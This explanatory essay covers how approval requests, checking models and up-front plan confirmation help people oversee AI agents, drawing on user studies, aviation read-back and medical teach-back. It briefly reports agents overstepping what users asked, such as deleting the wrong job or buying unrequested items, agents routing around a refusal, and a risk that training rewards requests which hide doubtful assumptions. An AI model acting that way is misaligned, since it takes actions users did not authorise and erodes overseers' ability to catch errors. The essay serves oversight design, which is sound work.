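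Both interpretations are probably true of some users. To find out how many, Anthropic could identify harmful actions in automatically approved sessions and count how many the user stopped in time. Even attentive monitoring works only for actions that someone can interrupt or undo, which is more often true of editing code than of sending email.

### Asking about fewer actions

Limits on optional questions exempt approval requests. Claude Code's auto mode reduces the number of approval requests by having a separate model check the riskier actions. That model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

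The check can also catch misunderstandings. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The check is designed to block this, because the user may have meant a different job and this one may have belonged to someone else.

On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. If these rates held for an agent that took 10,000 actions, 50 of them bad, the check would wrongly block about 40 harmless actions and miss about 9 bad ones.

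| | Ask about every action | Ask only about actions the check flags |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the user sees | 10,000 | About 81 |
| Share of requests that are bad | 0.5% | About half |
| Bad actions that go ahead without a request | 0 | 8 or 9 |
| Bad actions stopped if she refuses 13.6% of those she sees | About 7 | About 6 |
| Bad actions stopped if she refuses half of those she sees | 25 | About 21 |

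If the user pays the same attention to each request, having software check actions first stops slightly fewer errors, because some never reach her. It stops more only if seeing fewer requests makes her more careful, or if the software blocks flagged actions without relying on her answer. Auto mode mostly blocks them without relying on her. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user, and ordinary approval requests return after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

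It is uncertain whether fewer requests make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve every action. For a second group, a model approved eight routine actions and sent the other ten to the participant for approval, including all seven that went beyond the task. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

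| Who decides what to ask about | Requests per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (ask about everything) | 18 | 40% |
| A model | 10 | 46% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 67% |

People who saw fewer requests did not refuse more of the unrequested actions. The first two groups saw the same seven actions, and screening out routine requests brought no improvement. The third group's figure is hard to compare with theirs because its members saw a request only where they had chosen "ask", and those who most disliked an action could already have chosen "never".

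Eighteen requests took 142 seconds on average, which left little time for habituation to develop. Some approvals may also have been reasonable. In the first group, 88 percent approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have welcomed it. Excluding that call, the group approved 32 percent of the unrequested actions. An assistant that has screened out routine actions could at least explain why it is asking about a particular action, so that the user knows it isn't routine.

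### Wording a request so that errors stand out

Suppose a user asks an agent to "delete the old drafts". A typical request would be "Allow the assistant to delete files in Shared/Drafts?" A better one would be:

> "I'm taking 'old' to mean not opened since January. That covers 214 files in the team's shared folder, 61 of them written by other people. Nobody can restore them afterwards."

Below it are the choices "Delete only my 153", "Archive all 214" and "Delete all 214", and a box for typing something else.

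The request begins with the doubtful assumption because only the user knows what she meant by "old". *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin et al., 2026) lists built-in assumptions among the things that make an agent's work hard for people to verify. Zou's telephone callers also reacted more often to a wrong detail when it stood on its own than when it was inside a question. Neither study compares putting the assumption first with putting it last in the same request, so the benefit of this order is plausible but unproven. Since an agent can also be confidently wrong, it should begin with the assumption that would do the most harm if mistaken.

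The number of files and their owners let the user check the action's effect, but current products often leave such details out. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line, which people without technical knowledge usually can't judge. Previews of changes are more informative, but they mainly accompany file edits. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 of the 290 reports involved requests that showed a command rather than its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

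Smashing Magazine's *Designing For Agentic AI* (2026) advises designers to describe the action in plain language, and *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user could recover from it. Both proposals are sensible but untested. Yan's requests were in plain language and named the data, recipient or amount, yet people approved 40 percent of the unrequested actions, so clear wording is not enough by itself. The software should also count the files directly, because an agent's description of an action doesn't always match what the agent does.

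Offering real alternatives in a request makes the user compare options instead of just agreeing. The best evidence comes from *Options, Not Clicks*, which tested permission requests with 16 people doing nine tasks. When the software offered permissions limited to a particular folder or recipient, people granted lasting permission 3.5 times as often as with an ordinary "Always Allow" button. All of those lasting permissions were limited, whereas the ordinary button let the agent use the tool without restriction. People will apparently choose a safer option if it is as easy as the unsafe one. The experiment didn't test whether alternatives help people notice that the agent has misunderstood them.

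The alternatives have to be ones the user might want. Offering only "Delete all 214" and "Cancel" amounts to asking a yes-or-no question, and a long list takes more effort to read. The user also needs a box for typing something else, because she may pick the closest option if the right one is missing.

The box also lets her correct the agent in one step. A bare "no" stops this action but doesn't tell the agent what she meant. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal, so an agent that still interprets "old" as "not opened since January" might move the same 214 files to another folder. If she can type "only the ones from the 2024 campaign", the agent can revise its interpretation. The telephone studies support this indirectly, since callers needed more words to object to an error than to agree, and failed corrections led to more corrections.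 Nobody seems to have measured how much a correction box reduces false approvals.

### Requiring an active response

For a rare and severe action, the software can disable the approval button until the user has dealt with the important information. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues ran three experiments with security dialogs. Some designs only highlighted the key information, while others temporarily blocked the risky choice. In the third experiment, participants dismissed a long series of dialogs in which the highlighted field was useless, then saw one in which it contained critical information. Participants whose dialogs had blocked the choice were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those who saw ordinary dialogs.

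This is the strongest evidence for any of these designs, because the experiment habituated people first. *The Fog of Warnings* supports the same conclusion, since a different kind of response kept warnings from blending in with ordinary notifications. Both advantages depend on rarity, because users will learn to type without thinking if every deletion requires typing.

What the user has to type also matters. Many websites ask people to copy a displayed name before deleting something, but a user can copy the name correctly without noticing that it is the wrong one. The agent could instead ask a clarifying question, even when it is certain, such as "Which account do you want to delete?", without showing its own answer. If the user types "old-blog" and the agent was about to delete "shop", the software can detect the mismatch without relying on the user to notice it.

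### Asking users for their reasons

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI agents wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. It proposes about 20 remedies. One is "pre-commitment", in which users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, as in the account example. Another is "reasoning probes", which are short questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?"

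When a user gives a reason for approving an action, the reason can reveal a misunderstanding that a click would not. Suppose an agent asks to cancel a restaurant booking, and the user approves and writes "The room is double-booked anyway". Her reason suggests that she misread the request, so the agent can stop and ask before it cancels anything.

But writing a reason takes much longer than clicking. Suppose it takes 30 seconds, the agent is wrong 2 percent of the time, and the question lowers the false approval rate from 80 to 40 percent. The question then prevents harm in 0.8 percent of cases (0.02 × 0.4), so it is worth asking if an error would waste more than about an hour of the user's time. If the rate falls only to 70 percent, an error would have to waste more than four hours. These numbers are invented. The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues draws on earlier research and includes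 no trial that would supply real ones.

On these assumptions, asking users why they approve an action makes sense before deleting an account or sending a large payment, but would be absurd before renaming a file. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. Users who dislike a safeguard may turn it off. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start in a mode that skips permission checks. People may also get used to the question and write "looks fine" every time.

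Mitchell and colleagues identify another risk. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train agents, the training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans that tired users approve quickly. A request would then score well because it hides a doubtful assumption.

Developers could instead judge requests by how many planted errors users catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors occasionally and treating missed ones as a sign that the user needs a break or retraining. They warn that employers could misuse the results to monitor staff, and that people may learn to pass the test without supervising any better. Planted errors also take up users' time, and users should know in advance that they may encounter some. The software must discard every planted action, whatever the user answers, so that approving one never deletes a real file.

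## Confirming the whole task before work starts

Many of the actions an agent takes during a long task follow from a few initial decisions. In full confirmation, the agent presents those decisions to the user together before it starts, so that she can check them once and may not have to approve each action separately. This suits tasks that take many steps and a lot of time or money, but the result then depends heavily on how carefully she reads one message.

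### The procedure and an example

Before writing the message, the agent should look up whatever it can without changing anything, so that it can give actual figures. It then goes through four steps:

1. The agent states the goal, the limits, its assumptions, the actions it plans to take and what it will leave alone.
2. The user corrects anything that is wrong.
3. The agent restates the parts that changed, including any that changed as a result of her correction.
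4. Once she agrees, the agent starts work.

Suppose the owner of an online shop writes, "The kettle's been recalled. Refund everyone who bought one and tell them to stop using it." The recall covers the K20 model, sold since January 1. The agent searches the orders and replies as follows.

| Part | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Goal | Refund everyone who bought the recalled K20 kettle and warn them to stop using it |
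| Limits | $45 per customer, $10,800 in total, finished by 5 p.m. today |
| Assumptions | The recall covers kettles sold since March 1, which means 240 customers. Nobody has to send a kettle back |
| Planned actions | Email the warning to all 240, then refund the cards they paid with |
| Left alone | Other items in the same orders, the K20's page in the shop and the remaining stock |

The agent has the wrong start date, and its search for "K20" also found orders for the K200, a larger kettle that the recall doesn't cover.

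The owner has read the recall notice, so she corrects the date to "since January 1". The agent replies that this raises the number of customers from 240 to 312 and the cost from $10,800 to $14,040, and that everything else stays the same. If it had repeated only the new date, she would have agreed to spend another $3,240 without knowing it, and if it had repeated the whole message, she would have had to look for the differences herself.

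Confirming the task doesn't catch the other mistake. Of the 312 customers, 40 bought the larger kettle, the K200, and they will receive $1,800 in refunds and a false warning about a safe product. The message names the right model, so the owner could catch this only if she happened to know how many K20s she had sold. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the low-level details an agent passes to its tools. A one-line count by product code ("272 K20, 40 K200") would have exposed the error, but the agent would have to know to include it.

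### Read-back in air traffic control

Pilots and air traffic controllers confirm instructions all day. When a controller tells a pilot to climb to a certain altitude, the pilot repeats the instruction and the controller listens for mistakes.

Cardosi studied recordings from American control towers in 1993 and 1996 and found that pilots got no more than 1 percent of read-backs wrong, but controllers left 40 percent of those errors uncorrected. A later study of the controllers who handle aircraft near airports found errors in 6 percent of read-backs, and 92 percent of those errors went uncorrected. The studies used different methods, which may explain much of the gap. Multiplying each study's error rate by the share left uncorrected gives a range of 4 to 55 uncorrected errors per 1,000 read-backs.

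Even the lower figure is a warning for designers of assistants, because controllers are trained to listen for errors and still let four in ten pass. In the earlier studies, errors occurred only about once an hour on each frequency, so controllers heard many correct read-backs before a wrong one. Users who approve many harmless requests in a row are in much the same position.

An analysis of 386 incident reports found that similar call signs, heavy workload and expectations contributed most often to these failures. Some pilots accepted the instruction they expected instead of the one the controller gave. A user who expects the agent to have understood her may misread its summary in the same way.

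Researchers also count cases in which the pilot repeats the instruction correctly but the controller fails to notice that the instruction was wrong. A read-back therefore gives the person who issued an instruction a chance to catch her own mistake. An agent's summary can do the same for an owner who typed the wrong date.

These counts don't show how many errors the routine prevents, because they include no comparison with flights that didn't use it. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, reports that studies in the 1990s found more read-back errors as controllers' messages became more complex, and that researchers therefore recommended shorter messages. This suggests a drawback of full confirmation, which puts everything into one message. Unlike pilots, who had to remember a spoken message, a user can reread a written one, but she still has to compare every detail with what she wanted.

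### Teach-back in medicine

In teach-back, a doctor or nurse asks patients to explain the instructions in their own words and corrects any mistakes. *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* (Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues, 2020) describes it as an easy way to check what patients remember.

Reviewers disagree about how well teach-back works. Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues (2020), in *Teach-back*, start from the view that it improves patients' knowledge and ability to look after themselves. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, a systematic review of randomised trials, is more cautious. The trials differed so much in what they did and measured that an average effect would have been hard to interpret. The review also cites a recent meta-analysis of adult patients and carers, which found no consistent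 effect on knowledge. The meta-analysis found that patients became more confident about managing their health and followed advice better, but this evidence was of low to very low certainty.

The most impressive figures come from heart patients. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* reports that the share of patients readmitted within 30 days fell from 27.0 to 10.2 percent in a heart failure programme and from 25.8 to 12.0 percent in a programme for bypass patients. Both programmes combined teach-back with other changes to care, so we can't tell how much teach-back contributed. In a separate study, patients who answered the teach-back questions correctly in hospital were not significantly less likely to be readmitted. This is only weak evidence against the method, because staff were supposed to correct the patients who answered wrongly.

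Clinicians also overestimate how often they use teach-back. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a 2019 study in which trainee doctors believed they used it 60 percent of the time but actually used it 2.5 percent of the time. After training, the actual rate rose to 53 percent. Software can at least carry out a confirmation procedure every time.

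The pilot, the patient and the assistant all restate instructions before following them, but the effort comes from different people. In teach-back, a patient has to state the instructions herself instead of just nodding, and a professional checks whether she has understood them. An assistant restates instructions without effort, and the user who has to check the summary may be busy or bored. The summary therefore mostly tests whether the user is paying attention, and if the user approves a wrong one, the assistant doesn't find out about its mistake.

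To come closest to teach-back with the shop owner, the agent could ask her something like "Which kettles does the recall cover, and from what date?" before showing her its own answer. The earlier question about which account to delete works the same way.

### Requiring more evidence for some items

A full confirmation can treat items differently. Roque and Traum (2008), in *Degrees of Grounding Based on Evidence of Understanding*, studied soldiers training to request artillery strikes over a simulated radio. They analysed 17 fire missions containing 456 utterances and tracked how well the two sides had established each piece of information. The table shows four of the nine degrees of grounding they defined.

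| What happens after someone gives a piece of information | Degree of grounding |
|---|---|
| Nobody responds | Unacknowledged |
| The other side says "roger" | Agreed-Signal |
| The other side repeats the information | Agreed-Content |
| The other side repeats it, and the first speaker then has a chance to correct it | Agreed-Content+ |

Target numbers, which identify a mission for the rest of the exchange, needed the last of these degrees of confirmation. For other information, such as a report that a target had been destroyed, "roger" could be enough.

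In one exchange, a soldier gives the direction as 6120 and corrects it to 6210 only after his partner, who had heard him perfectly, repeats 6120.

In the transcript of another exchange, one side gives the target number AB001, the other repeats it as AB0001, and eleven seconds pass without an objection. A repetition followed by silence meets the strictest standard in the table, so the number counts as established even though the two versions differ. The mismatch may be a transcription error, but software should still compare the values as well as check that somebody repeated them.

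Roque and Traum caution that military radio exchanges are highly structured, and they did not test whether their standards prevented mistakes. The principle still transfers easily to the shop's agent, which could accept one general "yes" for the goal and the deadline but leave the recall's start date blank for the owner to fill in.

### Plan approval in current agents

Several agents have a form of full confirmation, usually called plan approval or plan mode. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent that writes a plan with seven sections: the goal, the context, files to modify, files to create, implementation steps, how to verify the result, and risks. The user can approve the plan or send it back with comments. The plan has no section for assumptions or for what the agent will leave alone, so the user may find it hard to spot a doubtful interpretation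 of the request among the steps.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) presents a research system for tasks on the web. The user can edit the system's plan directly or describe a change, and the system doesn't act until she presses "Accept Plan" or types "accept". Its developers expect this to show early where the user and the agent understand the task differently, and to reduce the effort needed later. The plan she sees differs from the one the agent uses internally, so the software has to translate her edits, which could introduce another misunderstanding.

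Amazon's Bedrock Agents service offers two kinds of check, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A person can approve a proposed action, or the agent can hand control back so the person can change the details or add information. The second option would suit the shop owner better, because she could supply the right date.

Programmers who use agents often recommend planning. One programmer in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) asks for a plan without any code when his request is vague, so that he can review it before the agent does a lot of work. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers said that agents misread goals and overlooked constraints when plans left too much out. But the developers didn't always know in advance how much detail an agent would need.

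There is less evidence about whether planning improves results. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) tested a plan mode for spreadsheets with 24 people, and its findings informed the plan mode in Microsoft Excel. Planning changed how participants exchanged information with the AI and improved their view of the collaboration. But the experiment with clarifying questions showed that people can feel better understood without catching more errors. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) says that whether the plans programmers store with their code improve the work is still an open question. It proposes comparing how quickly projects accept changes made with and without a plan, and how often they later reverse them.

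### When a plan looks right but isn't

*Plan-Then-Execute*, by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, tested how well people judge an agent's plan. The researchers divided 248 people into four groups, based on whether they could edit the plan or only read it, and whether they could intervene while the agent worked or only watch. Each participant used the agent, which ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, for six simulated tasks, three with correct plans and three with flawed ones. Participants were asked whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and an answer was scored as right if they trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one.

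The table combines the groups that could edit with those that couldn't. The averages were calculated from the published figures, and plan quality is scored from 1 to 5.

| Task | Flaw in the agent's plan | Judged the plan rightly, reading only | Judged the plan rightly, with editing | Plan quality before and after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Both exchanges in one step | 16% | 20% | 2.0 → 2.3 |
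| Pay a credit card debt | No step to find the full card number | 16% | 19% | 3.0 → 2.9 |
| Book a TV repair | A last step the agent can't carry out | 6% | 9% | 3.0 → 2.8 |
| Set alarms | None | 96% | 85% | 5.0 → 4.5 |
| Book flights | None | 85% | 86% | 5.0 → 4.7 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 81% | 80% | 5.0 → 4.7 |

People trusted nearly every plan, including the flawed ones, and being able to edit a plan hardly helped them tell which were flawed. Editing improved the currency plan a little but made the three correct plans worse. He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest that the plans misled people because they were clearly organised and covered most of each request. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

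These scores probably understate how well people check plans. The flaws concerned how the software worked, not what the user wanted. The currency plan, for instance, listed both exchanges correctly but failed because the software could turn each main step into only one action, a rule participants had learned in a tutorial. In the credit card task, the agent got the right result 78 percent of the time when nobody intervened, so people who trusted that plan were usually right about the outcome even though the study scored them as wrong.

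The trip to Japan shows a different weakness of plan approval, because the agent had a correct plan but still chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded 6 percent of the time when nobody could intervene, and 23 percent when people could step in during the work but couldn't edit the plan. Across all the tasks, about a third of attempts with a fully correct plan still failed, and nearly half of those failures involved a wrong detail in an action. Current models should make fewer such mistakes than GPT-3.5-turbo, but a user still can't prevent them by approving a plan.

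### Getting people to question the plan

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried to make people think harder about plans. They gave 214 participants five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant ones.

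After a first look, one group had to pick a step and work out what the AI had assumed in choosing it. A second group had to identify the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and didn't increase cognitive load, but combining the exercises may have been ineffective or even harmful. Participants thought the second group's "what if" exercise was more helpful than looking for assumptions.

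Participants saw the finished draft before they did the exercise, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if they had only a plan. Still, it suggests that users should find some of the assumptions themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions for the user. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully. The two studies used different tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive.

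For the kettle recall, the agent could ask, "Which of my assumptions is most likely to be wrong?" and list the start date, the product code and the decision not to collect the kettles as options. The owner would have to consider all three to choose one, which takes longer than clicking "Start" but far less time than approving 312 refunds.

### When one confirmation can replace many

If the owner took five seconds to approve each refund, approving all 312 would take her 26 minutes. Most of that time would be wasted, because the same decisions about the model and the date determine every refund, and if those are right, there is little left to check. One full confirmation can therefore replace many small ones when the actions follow from the same decisions and the agent already knows the details.

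Confirming the whole task up front doesn't replace everything the small confirmations did. Each request would have named the product, so the owner would have had 40 chances to notice a K200. Showing her a random sample of the orders recovers much of this protection. A sample of 10 would include at least one K200 about 75 percent of the time, and a sample of 20 about 94 percent of the time. She would still have to notice it, but she would be reading 20 lines instead of 312.

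A single confirmation at the start isn't enough when important details, such as the final price of a flight, emerge only during the work. It also can't catch mistakes the agent makes later. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends previewing the plan, then separately confirming any action that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope. In the main experiment in *When Should Users Check?*, 48 people finished tasks 13.5 percent faster when they could check the agent's work partway through instead of only at the end, and 81 percent preferred this.

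### When the plan goes out of date

An agent can no longer safely rely on a plan the user approved when the facts change, the user changes her mind or the agent discovers that an assumption was wrong. In an early study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, some people who had been able to review the plan beforehand still changed it after they saw the agent's first answer. The coding agent with the seven-section plan can draw up a new one when a failed test reveals a deeper problem, pieces of software conflict or the task's scope changes.

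Agents often fail to recognise that a plan has gone wrong. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72 percent of failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 percent of those cases, or about 63 percent of all failed runs, no agent acted on it. Some agents noticed that they were repeating themselves and made a new plan, but they kept the mistaken belief behind the old one and soon got stuck again.

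Making a new plan should therefore include reviewing the assumptions as well as the steps. Designers can attach a simple test to each assumption for the software to run without relying on the agent's judgement. For example, before sending any refunds, the shop's software could check that the list still contains 312 customers and that the supplier hasn't updated the recall notice.

If a test fails, the agent should stop and confirm again. The second message should say what has changed, what the agent now proposes and, unlike the first, what it has already done. Suppose the supplier adds another kettle, the K30, to the recall after the agent has emailed all 312 customers and refunded 150 of them. The owner can still hold the other 162 refunds, but she can't unsend the emails, and she may want to write to those customers again before the agent does anything else.
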